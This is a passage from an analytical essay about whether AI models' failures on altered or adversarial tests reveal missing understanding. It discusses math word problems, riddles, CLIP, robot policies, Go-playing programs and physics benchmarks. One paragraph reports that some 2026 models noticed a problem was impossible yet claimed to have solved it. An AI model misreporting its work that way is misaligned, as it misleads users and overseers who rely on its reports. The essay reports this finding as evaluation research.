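| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers made little difference to the best models, but the irrelevant clause hurt every model in the table. Extra length can't explain this for o1-preview, which did as well as ever with two more clauses that it had to use. (The often-quoted drop of 65% is Phi-3-mini's, in percentage points, measured from its score on the whole of GSM8K.)

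Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models don't reason logically but try to reproduce steps from their training data. Part of their evidence is that a model's score varied between sets of 100 variants, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. But suppose a model had an independent 79.1% chance of solving each problem, which was Gemma2-9B's average. Its scores on such sets would have a standard deviation of

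√(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) ≈ 0.041,

or 4.1 points. Gemma2-9B's was only 3.0, so occasional slips would be enough to produce this much variation.

The evidence for an average drop with new names and numbers is also weaker than it looks. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated this part of the study with 20 of the models, using an analysis that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, although chance alone would produce about one. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and correcting for this left only four significant results. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, since 100 original problems are too few to reveal a small one. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under a different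 test that other critics prefer, but they don't think such testing adds much to their argument.

Długosz and colleagues did not test the effect of adding irrelevant clauses, but GPT-4o's fall from 94.9% to 63.1% when they were added is much too large to be luck. Mirzadeh and colleagues give no human scores, so it is harder to say how often a person would make the same mistakes. In one problem, a customer buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and plans to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A student might do the same, assuming that a teacher wouldn't mention the donation for no reason.

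Other mistakes are harder to excuse. In one problem, o1-preview was given the current prices of some school supplies, told that prices were 10% lower last year, and asked what the buyer should pay now. It calculated last year's total instead.

### Newer models

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 original problems in seven ways and gave them to four models. The table shows some of the results. Heavily altered problems are given more weight in every row except the top one.

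| Problems | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Reworded | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| With irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| With conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Irrelevant sentences had almost no effect on o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. They may have been easier to ignore than the clauses in GSM-Symbolic, which were written to sound relevant. But these sentences still lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 21 points. The weakness that looked like a general limit of language models in 2024 was therefore much smaller in at least some models a year later.

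Golsefid found a different weakness when testing models on unanswerable problems. The models flagged missing essential information more than 90% of the time. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise, the three stronger models scored only 7–8% for flagging it, and usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. phi4-mini, the weakest model on ordinary problems, scored 47%. The instructions asked for a final number, which might have made the models less likely to flag an impossible premise. However, the models flagged missing information under the same instructions, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

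Models released in 2026 can make a similar mistake in more advanced work. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that they sometimes notice that a problem is impossible and still claim to have solved it. In several cases, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 returned the numbers that would be correct if one gauge reading were left out. A model that notices a contradiction does not lack the ability to detect it, so its wrong report must have some other cause, such as a tendency to always hand in an answer.

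### The surgeon riddle

In an old riddle, a father and son are in a car crash that kills the father. The surgeon who is about to operate on the son says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The listener has to explain how this is possible, and the traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models reliably answered the surgeon riddle, but still said that the surgeon was the mother when the text was altered to state that the mother had died in the crash or to stress that the surgeon was a man. Some users took these errors as proof that the models could not reason at all.

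The mistake is good evidence that the models were repeating a familiar answer, but weaker evidence that they couldn't work out who was related to whom. A researcher could test whether they can by presenting the same facts without the wording of the riddle. If a model then answered correctly, it could evidently work out the relationship, and the familiar wording must have led it to answer without working it out.

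*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) supports this second explanation. It compared models with people on altered riddles and found that the riddle format triggers unsuitable strategies in models. It did not identify which features of the format are responsible, and it leaves open whether the same thing happens outside riddles.

### Two opposed defaults

When a model solves the original problem but fails the altered one, researchers have to decide which result is misleading about its ability. Morgan's Canon, which Geirhos and colleagues recommend for neural networks, favours discounting the success as the result of a shortcut.

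Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers apply this kind of caution in only one direction. They rely on the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics in 1965. Chomsky thought that people must know a system of grammatical rules, since they can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that Chomsky took this knowledge to be unconscious, and a speaker who loses track of a long sentence still has it.

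In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone described competence as a system's internal knowledge and performance as the behaviour that expresses it. Millière and Rathkopf avoid the word "knowledge", which might seem to apply only to people. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for success on a task under ideal conditions.

A student can do well on a test by cheating, or do badly because of anxiety despite knowing the material. Psychologists look for both kinds of mismatch between performance and competence in people. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers studying language models look almost exclusively for the first kind, good performance without competence. They suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish not to treat machines as human, but they cite Buckner's point that replacing one bias with another doesn't make people impartial.

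They also object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. A network that had learned a general method for addition would be competent even if nobody adds that way, whereas one that looked up every sum in a memorised table wouldn't be, because it couldn't add new numbers.

Either default can do harm when the evidence is weak. Suppose one researcher starts out 20% confident that a model has some ability and another starts out 80% confident. If the model fails a test that competent models fail 60% of the time and shortcut users fail 90% of the time, their confidence falls only to 14% and 73%, and they still disagree mainly because of where they started. If it instead fails two independent tests that competent models fail only 10% of the time and shortcut users still fail 90% of the time, their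 confidence falls to about 0.3% and 5%. Good tests make the choice of default much less important, and to design them, researchers need to know what could make a competent model fail.

### When something other than the ability causes the failure

Millière and Rathkopf call such causes auxiliary factors and describe three kinds that affect language models: task demands, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms.

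A task demand is something that a test requires in addition to the ability under study. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways to test whether a model has learned English grammar. A researcher can ask the model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Asking adds a task demand, because the model must also make a judgement about language and report it. Across six models, checking the probabilities generally worked better than asking or about as well. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to the question does not prove that a model lacks the grammatical rule.

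Task demands can also make a comparison with people unfair. One group of researchers found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. Millière and Rathkopf recount that when Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

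The best-known example of a task demand is counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which language models have often got wrong. A model receives text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Grzankowski and colleagues explain that "strawberry" might arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model does not directly receive the letters inside each piece. They compare this to a problem with perception. Someone who miscounts the letters on a distant sign may only need glasses, so the mistake is weak evidence that they can't count.

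A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so it cannot solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer at once. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation and lets it build on earlier results. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested this with questions about deeply nested sentences. On the hard questions about plausible events, Claude answered 18.0% correctly without reasoning first and 58.8% with it. When the events were implausible, so that common sense could not help it guess who did what, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 60.8%. Most of the failures without reasoning were therefore poor evidence of what the model could do, but about 40% of the answers were still wrong with reasoning, and those need another explanation.

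More computation can help a model even if it writes nothing down. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats part of its internal processing before it answers. In one example, someone making small lamps out of jars and glow sticks needed bigger jars, and the model had to fill in what was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

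This excuse does not apply to the kiwi problem, because all the models tested in GSM-Symbolic could write out their steps, and o1-preview was trained to reason at length before answering.

Interference occurs when a system has learned a good method but another process disrupts it. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language come to mind first. Millière and Rathkopf point to small networks that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but still made mistakes because of answers they had memorised earlier. The altered surgeon riddle could be a similar case if the memorised answer overrides a correct reading of the text.

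### The dispute over letter strings

Researchers have argued at length over one proposed auxiliary factor. Suppose ABC changes to ABE, and you have to change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models solved problems like this, and other new analogy problems, at least as well as the average person.

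Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then changed the order of the alphabet. In an alphabet that began X L K W B F, for instance, if XLK changes to XLB, then LKW should change to LKF. The models did worse on these problems, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems also require counting. To move two places forward in an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to keep track of each letter's position, and models did not do this reliably without a tool such as a code interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep track of positions, but may find this easy because they can look back at the alphabet on the page. On this view, the models may have understood the analogy but been unable to carry it out.

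This reply can be tested. If counting is the obstacle, a model that can run code to count should solve the altered problems about as well as the original ones. A model without code should struggle even to name the letter two places after K in the new alphabet, with no analogy involved. If it answered that question easily but still got the analogies wrong, that would be evidence for Lewis and Mitchell's view.

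Even if the reply is right that the altered test was unfair, it raises a doubt about the earlier successes. Models have seen the ordinary alphabet many times, so they may know that E comes two letters after C without counting. Their success with it might therefore reflect familiarity with its sequences as well as a grasp of the analogy.

### People make systematic mistakes too

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although in the Bible Noah built the Ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Grzankowski and colleagues report that early and small language models often gave the same answer, and suggest that the surgeon riddle works in much the same way. In both cases, a familiar question triggers a learned answer before the details are checked.

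They also compare some of models' false statements to a well-known memory error. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream, wake" often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. The usual explanation is that each word on the list activates related words in memory. Nobody concludes from such errors that people have no memory, or that those who fall for the Moses illusion can't tell Moses from Noah.

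These examples suggest that a system can have an ability and still fail in predictable ways, but they don't show that any particular failure by a model is equally harmless. We excuse people's mistakes because we have plenty of other evidence that they have the ability. Most people who answer "two" know who built the Ark, and they can correct themselves when someone points out the name. We should excuse a model's mistake too if the model can answer correctly when the wording draws attention to the changed detail.

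Human mistakes are also a reason to measure how often people fail on the same items. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less easily fooled by the altered surgeon riddle than models are. If hardly anyone made the mistake, the comparison with the Moses illusion would explain how the mistake arises but would not weaken it as evidence that models lack the ability.

### What does the ability include?

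Before blaming a failure on an auxiliary factor, researchers have to decide which skills are part of the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem and illustrate it with belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts something they believe. If that discomfort is part of what it means to believe something, a system that never feels such discomfort has no beliefs. On a much looser definition, anything that makes simple assertions or chooses between actions has beliefs, including a chess computer.

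The same question arises about the kiwi problem. If the ability under test is arithmetic, o1-mini's answer doesn't show that the model lacks it, because 44 + 58 + 83 is 185. But if the ability is solving word problems, deciding which numbers matter is a large part of it, and the model failed at the part the problem was testing. A defender of the model who calls the irrelevant clause an unfair distraction is adopting the narrower definition, in which the ability is only arithmetic.

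A critic can also misuse definitions by adding requirements that only people meet. Many people work out sums with pen and paper, but a system could understand arithmetic without doing so. Millière and Rathkopf recommend using human abilities as an initial guide to what to look for, without treating every human feature as a requirement. Settling what the ability includes before seeing the results helps prevent defenders from narrowing the definition after a failure and critics from widening it after a success.

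### How to test an excuse

Every test demands something besides the ability it is meant to measure, so someone defending a model can always attribute its failure to one of those other demands. Such an explanation is useful only if the defender can say in advance which change to the test would let the model succeed. For example, if a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because it reads tokens rather than individual letters, it should do better when there are spaces between the letters. If it still miscounts, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

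Długosz and colleagues applied a test like this to GSM-Symbolic. If large numbers caused the lower scores, letting a model write a program to do the arithmetic should help. It did help phi-2, a small model. Neither the difference between the original problems and the variants nor the effect of large numbers was still significant. With new answer formats in ordinary language, Llama-3-8B's accuracy dropped sharply and it gave many empty answers. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral lost accuracy on the variants only with the original prompt, and were at least partly immune to the effect of large numbers. Długosz and colleagues could explain these two models' results only by patterns learned in training, though they acknowledge that the models might instead be extremely sensitive to the prompt's format.

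Arithmetic errors don't explain every model's lack of robustness. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that running code did not make a model more robust on the GSM-Symbolic variants. The model could already do school arithmetic reliably in ordinary language, so the code had little to fix. Running code also doesn't help if a model misreads the problem, because the program it writes will do the wrong calculation.

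Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested whether models fail only because they haven't been shown that a problem might contain irrelevant information. They replaced the usual eight worked examples with eight that each included an irrelevant clause and a solution that ignored it. A person would probably learn from these examples to ignore such clauses. Llama-3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This makes the explanation less plausible for these two small models, although their larger successors may respond differently.

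A change can also restore success by giving the model too much help. In another experiment, the eight worked examples were solutions to other versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, so a model could succeed by copying the steps and replacing the numbers. Some models that were weak on the original benchmark improved a great deal, which may show only that they were good at copying. Researchers can check for this by testing whether a system without the ability would succeed with the same help.

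In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) intervened inside Llama-3.3-70B to test whether interference causes the failures. They wrote their own irrelevant clauses because the GSM-Symbolic researchers had not released theirs. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another, and Qu and Gomes looked for heads that affected whether the model began to use the irrelevant clause. When they doubled the output of 134 heads that tended to work against using it, the model solved 51% of the problems it had previously got wrong.

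Doubling the output of about as many randomly chosen heads elsewhere in the model fixed 19% of the mistakes, so some of them were unstable enough for almost any disturbance to fix. The other 32 percentage points are evidence that the targeted heads matter. But the experiment covered only problems the model had failed, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the same change would spoil.

It is less clear that the interference came from outside the ability. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a cause of failure is auxiliary if it lies in parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal successes. Qu and Gomes switched off 297 heads, including those 134, while the model worked on ordinary problems it had always solved. Its accuracy fell to 2%, compared with 98% when they switched off 297 randomly chosen heads. In most of the resulting mistakes they examined, the model had read the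 problem correctly but chosen the wrong operations.

The irrelevant clause therefore seems to disrupt the mechanism the model uses to decide what to add, subtract or multiply. By Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, this is a weakness in the model's ability to solve word problems, though the model has enough of that ability to solve most ordinary ones.

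## Are robustness failures only gaps in the training data?

A model may fail on an unusual input because its training data contained nothing similar. This defence of the model, the coverage view, is simpler than blaming the answer format or interference from memory. It holds that a robustness failure shows only a gap in the training data, which more examples would fix.

### The case for blaming the data

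Every learner is competent only within some range. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defends an extreme version of this idea, arguing that it makes no sense to call a system generally intelligent without specifying a range of tasks, how often each task comes up and what resources the system may use. According to Majumdar, this applies to people too. They routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and they interpret language easily only because they have long experience of the contexts in which others use it. Because Majumdar offers definitions and proofs instead of experiments, the argument shows that the coverage view is consistent, but not that missing data explains any particular failure.

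The view is most convincing when the data don't determine which rule the designers intended. Marcus's small network learned to return even numbers and then gave nonsense for odd ones. Its examples fitted the rule "return the number" and the rule "return the number if it is even, and otherwise return zero" equally well. More even numbers would not have distinguished the two rules. Alavi, drawing on earlier work by Lin and colleagues, states the general point. Two causal accounts can predict the same training data but differ on which cue will remain reliable when conditions change. No method that learns from those data alone can determine which account is right, however many examples it gets. The underspecified training procedures that D'Amour and colleagues studied are a practical version of this problem. A network that ends up with the wrong rule in such a case lacked information that a better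 learning method could not have supplied.

### Going beyond the examples

Critics reply that understanding is what lets a learner handle cases unlike its examples. If the student who did well only on her own tutor's tests had understood arithmetic, she could also have done the other instructors' sums, even though she had never practised them. A learner that needs examples from every part of a subject lacks the understanding that the critics say is missing.

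Both sides agree that the model failed and that the relevant examples were missing. They disagree about what a system with the ability would have done without those examples. Asking what a person would do doesn't settle this, because a person and a network that see the same examples don't have the same information. Someone who saw only even numbers would almost certainly guess "return the number". But that person, unlike the network, has years of experience with other rules, most of which don't treat odd numbers as a special case.

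### A test by repair

It is more informative to supply some of the missing examples and see what changes. Suppose a model fails on a whole family of inputs, such as the odd numbers. Researchers add some members of the family to its training data and hold back the rest. Let *a* be the fall in the error rate on the members they added, and *h* the fall on the members they held back. Then

*t* = *h* / *a*

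measures how far the repair spreads. A lookup table would store the added odd numbers and learn nothing about the others, so *t* would be 0. A network that had now settled on "return the number" would have a *t* close to 1. In that case the model has learned something general, and its earlier failure looks like a lack of information. If *t* is close to 0, the new data have only covered up the failure, and the next unfamiliar member of the family will expose it again.

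The amount of extra training data needed to fix a failure also matters. If ten odd numbers are enough, the network probably already had most of what it needed, but if it takes ten million, the extra training may have built an ability the network lacked before.

Removing one shortcut from the training data can protect a model against other shortcuts that it still uses. In the example with cows and camels, the weights were 2.20 for the animal's shape, 2.94 for the background and 1.39 for a fence. When background and fence both mislead, the total is 2.20 − 2.94 − 1.39 = −2.13 and the model is wrong. If someone edits the training pictures so that the background no longer predicts the animal, the total becomes 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81 and the model is right, even though the fences are unchanged. Alavi proves that in the simple linear model, once the intended cue outweighs all the remaining shortcuts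 together, the model is right for every combination of misleading shortcuts, provided the intended cue itself is correct. The model in the example still uses the fence, and would still go wrong if the shape were misleading or hard to make out.

A repair can also fail because of errors in the repair data. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single edit among 1,000 examples changed the intended cue but kept the old label. The other examples were free of errors, so the model could fit this one only by ignoring the intended cue. After 873 training steps, its accuracy on the worst-affected group had fallen to zero. A penalty on large weights made the model more tolerant of such errors.

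### CLIP and drawings

Networks trained on ImageNet's photographs do badly on drawings of the same objects. CLIP does much better, and in 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues found that its advantage came mainly from the mixture of images it had trained on, rather than from the captions, the training objective or the number of images. This fits the coverage view, but CLIP's training images come from the web, which includes many drawings, so CLIP might have seen near copies of the test items.

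In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues looked for such copies in LAION-400M, the public collection used to train open versions of CLIP. It contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a benchmark of sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of only 0.04% of them. CLIP recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in LAION-400M, but only 35% of those with no similar image there.

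The researchers then removed every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet picture did, which eliminated 8.3 million of about 201 million images. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. They estimate that a network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP kept roughly 85% of its lead over such a network.

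By the repair test, this looks like general learning, because drawings in the training data helped CLIP with test drawings that had no close match there. But the researchers had removed only the closest matches, so if a test picture was a sketch of a dog, sketches of other animals stayed in the training data.

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated how many drawings and other renditions remained in the version of the collection from which the earlier study had removed close matches for six benchmarks. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural images, which keep fine surface texture, or as renditions such as sketches and paintings, whose textures are flat or simplified. Using classifiers trained on these labels, they found that at least 6.4% of that version, about 12 million images, were still renditions. In ImageNet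 the figure was at least 0.4%, or about 5,000 images.

They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images, with no known renditions. It did markedly worse on renditions, and they concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to unfamiliar kinds of image.

"Illusion" is a fair word for the belief that CLIP had learned to recognise drawings from photographs alone, but it is too strong for the earlier experiment's finding that a model that has seen many drawings can recognise others that are not very similar to them. CLIP learned something general about drawings, but it needed drawings to learn it. A critic can reasonably say that a system with a firm grasp of what dogs look like should have needed fewer. The 2023 study leaves open whether CLIP could recognise a sketch of a dog after seeing photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, but no sketches of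 dogs. Removing every drawing of a dog from the training data and keeping everything else would be a cleaner repair test than either experiment.

### A robot arm and two cameras

A more controlled example comes from robotics, where a network called a policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded episodes. The researchers told three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three instead tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the collection.

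The researchers blame how the collection was assembled. It combines many smaller datasets whose scenes, camera positions and tasks hardly overlap. A policy can therefore often infer its task from the look of the scene, without using the instruction.

They measure the strength of such a link on a scale from 0, where the camera position carries no information about the instruction, to 1, where it determines the instruction completely. For two equally large datasets with no camera positions or instructions in common, the strength is

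*I* = 4 / (*C* + 4),

where *C* is the variety within the datasets, measured in bits. If each contains one camera position and one instruction, *C* is 0 and *I* is 1. If each contains two equally common positions and two equally common instructions, independently combined, *C* is 4 and *I* falls to 0.5. So more variety within each dataset weakens the shortcut even if the datasets still have nothing in common.

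Xing and colleagues tested this idea with a real robot arm. They filmed one object, paired with one instruction, only from camera position A, and another object, paired with its own instruction, only from position B. They used these recordings to adapt π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, and then swapped the camera positions.

| Data added | Shortcut use (0 = none) | Success with positions swapped |
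|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 20% |
| A third object, filmed from both positions | 0 | 75% |
| Artificial views of the original scenes from the other position | 0.15 | 55% |

After the third object was added, the policy usually succeeded with the combinations that had failed, even though none of the new recordings showed them. This makes the third object an unusually clean test of repair. The data also still linked the camera position to the instruction. If the third object made up half the recordings, *I* would be 0.4, and the second object's instruction would still never have been the right one to follow from position A. The artificial views did show the missing combinations but helped less, perhaps because generated images are imperfect.

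This is good evidence that the original failure came from missing information, although the experiment involved only one arm, two camera positions and three objects. It also suggests that the number of situations in a dataset is a poor measure of its coverage. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. One policy's success rate on new combinations dropped to zero because the extra positions had created new shortcuts.

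### Superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and with enough search it plays far better than any person.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack a fixed copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker could check what KataGo's network would do in any position but had no access to its parameters. The first attack caused KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained a new attacker against KataGo with the rule added.

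The new attacker exploits a different weakness, described on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

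This attack won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Yet amateurs beat the attacking program. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the program's games and, without a computer's help, beat a leading KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

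From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Over the following months, the original attack stopped working almost entirely. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this and other defences would hold against new attackers. They tried nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other, and they built a new Go program from a vision transformer. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

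| Program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Ring attack, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on the two attacks above | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
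| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing.

After nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers in the series. Its training data contained games against every one of them, so only new attackers can test whether the improvement extends beyond them. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary, concludes that the robustness "does not transfer to unseen adversaries". The new ring attacks differ from the old ones in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these differences subtle, and none of them makes the attack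 harder to defend against. Novices learn the defence easily once someone explains it.

The win rates understate how well the repair worked, though, because an attacker searches for whatever weakness remains. If training had fixed 99% of possible ring positions, a good attacker would steer every game into the other 1%. The repair did generalise to some extent. At 4,096 positions per move, the original attack had won 97% of games against the undefended program, while the separately trained attacker won only 4% against the defended one, down from 81% at 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that the defences increased the computing an attacker needs.

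One commenter discussing the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with a couple of faults that more training would remove, or it might have a vast number of faults, so someone could always train another successful attacker. The later results fall between the two. Most of the reliable attacks exploit the same weakness in judging rings, which suggests one fault more than a vast number of unrelated ones, but the training examples have not removed it.

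The network's design doesn't seem to be the reason. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for large groups. The vision transformer tested this suggestion, and it lost to ring attacks too. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since a program that only plays opponents like itself may never explore the positions these attacks create. That would be a gap in the training data, and they suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might close it. Even if it did, KataGo would have needed an enormous number of examples to learn what a beginner can learn from a short explanation.

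### Fifty new physics problems

Success on new problems is evidence too, and a recent example is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only repeat their training data. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and each answer is a number or list of numbers that is hard to guess.

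GPT-6 Astra, working on its own with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. Each agent had one attempt at the full set.

Many of the problems are variations on published work. One concerns a model of a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, which the contributor adapted from a paper about five dimensions. To solve it, an agent has to find or remember the earlier calculation, change the equations to suit four dimensions, and solve them numerically. Gemini and GLM used formulas from the paper that are valid only in five dimensions. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting values from a related paper although the question specified different ones. These mistakes resemble the wrong answers to the altered surgeon riddle.

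GPT-6 Astra avoided such mistakes on all but possibly one problem, which no agent solved. That problem gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it, and the solution depends partly on an unusual reading of the question. Access to the right papers can't explain Astra's score, because the weaker agents could search the web too. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain it. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right. A model that had copied the experts' solutions would have reproduced the errors.

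Still, the score depends heavily on what Astra had learned from earlier physics. It solved 46 problems without web search, and many of them require detailed formulas from the literature, so it must have memorised much of it. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their problems, so material about those problems could have reached an AI developer. The problems also extend existing results with known techniques. In the researchers' experience, agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems, or at replacing a problem that is too hard with a better one.

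The literature didn't contain the answers, so Astra had to work out which parts of an old calculation still applied and change the rest. A defender of the coverage view could argue that the literature had covered everything Astra needed, but this extra work counts against that reply.

### How new must a problem be?

Someone might still object that a four-dimensional version of a five-dimensional problem isn't really new. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this kind of objection is a difficulty for anyone who uses the robustness argument. They discuss it using false-belief tasks, in which a character typically doesn't know that someone has moved an object, and a child or a model has to say where the character will look for it. Changing the characters' names is a minor variation, while inventing a quite different situation in which people hold different beliefs is a major one. If a model's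 training data include the original story, a version with new names could reasonably count as contamination, even though a search for exact copies wouldn't find it.

So a fair test needs items that differ substantially from the training data, but it is unclear how large the difference should be. A critic who says that a model has merely seen similar problems needs to say how similar is too similar. If the standard excludes anything resembling past experience, people would fail it too, because they also depend on earlier exposure. In one well-known logic puzzle, people do far better when the rule they have to check is familiar, such as a minimum drinking age, than when it concerns letters and numbers. Grzankowski and colleagues note that even human creativity relies extensively on imitating and rearranging what people have met before.

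The experiments with CLIP show that a judgment of robustness can depend heavily on what counts as a new input. The training data contained no very close match for the sketches in the 2023 study, but sketches were a familiar kind of picture. CLIP looks robust if a new input only has to lack a very close match, but its robustness looks like an illusion if the input has to be an unfamiliar kind of picture.

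A single standard may be unnecessary. A test item only has to be new enough to separate understanding from some particular rival explanation, as with the stars and moons. Even an item close to the training data can do this. The four-dimensional black hole is very similar to the five-dimensional one, but copying the old formulas gives the wrong number, so a correct answer rules out copying. Changing only the names in a false-belief task would rule out very little, since a model could repeat the remembered answer and be right. An item that looks exotic can also be useless if a shortcut happens to work on it.

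### Can both diagnoses be right?

A gap in the training data explains how a failure came about, but the resulting model may still lack understanding. Similarly, a pupil who missed the lessons on fractions has a good excuse but still doesn't understand fractions. KataGo's training data in 2022 probably contained very few rings of stones, and KataGo was also unable to evaluate them correctly.

The two diagnoses conflict when a defender argues that a failure caused by a gap in the training data is no evidence against the ability. That argument has some force for Marcus's network, because its training examples did not determine what to do with odd numbers. It is much weaker for KataGo, because the same rule governs capturing a ring and capturing any other group, and KataGo's search applies that rule exactly. A player who understood capture in general would have had enough information to see the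 danger.

Before the repair, the robot policy often followed the camera position instead of the instruction, which was good evidence that it had a poor grasp of what the instructions meant in those scenes. But training on recordings of just one more object was enough for it to do much better with combinations it had never seen, so the earlier failure was poor evidence about what a policy of the same design could learn. A list of failures is therefore not enough to show that deep learning itself can't produce an ability. Stronger evidence would be a series of well-designed repairs that repeatedly fail to improve performance beyond the cases they target. Among these examples, only the ring attacks on Go programs come close to that.

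## Can looking inside a network show whether it understands?

A model could pass every robustness test and still produce its answers in a way that few people would call understanding. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known example in 1981.

### The lookup-table machine

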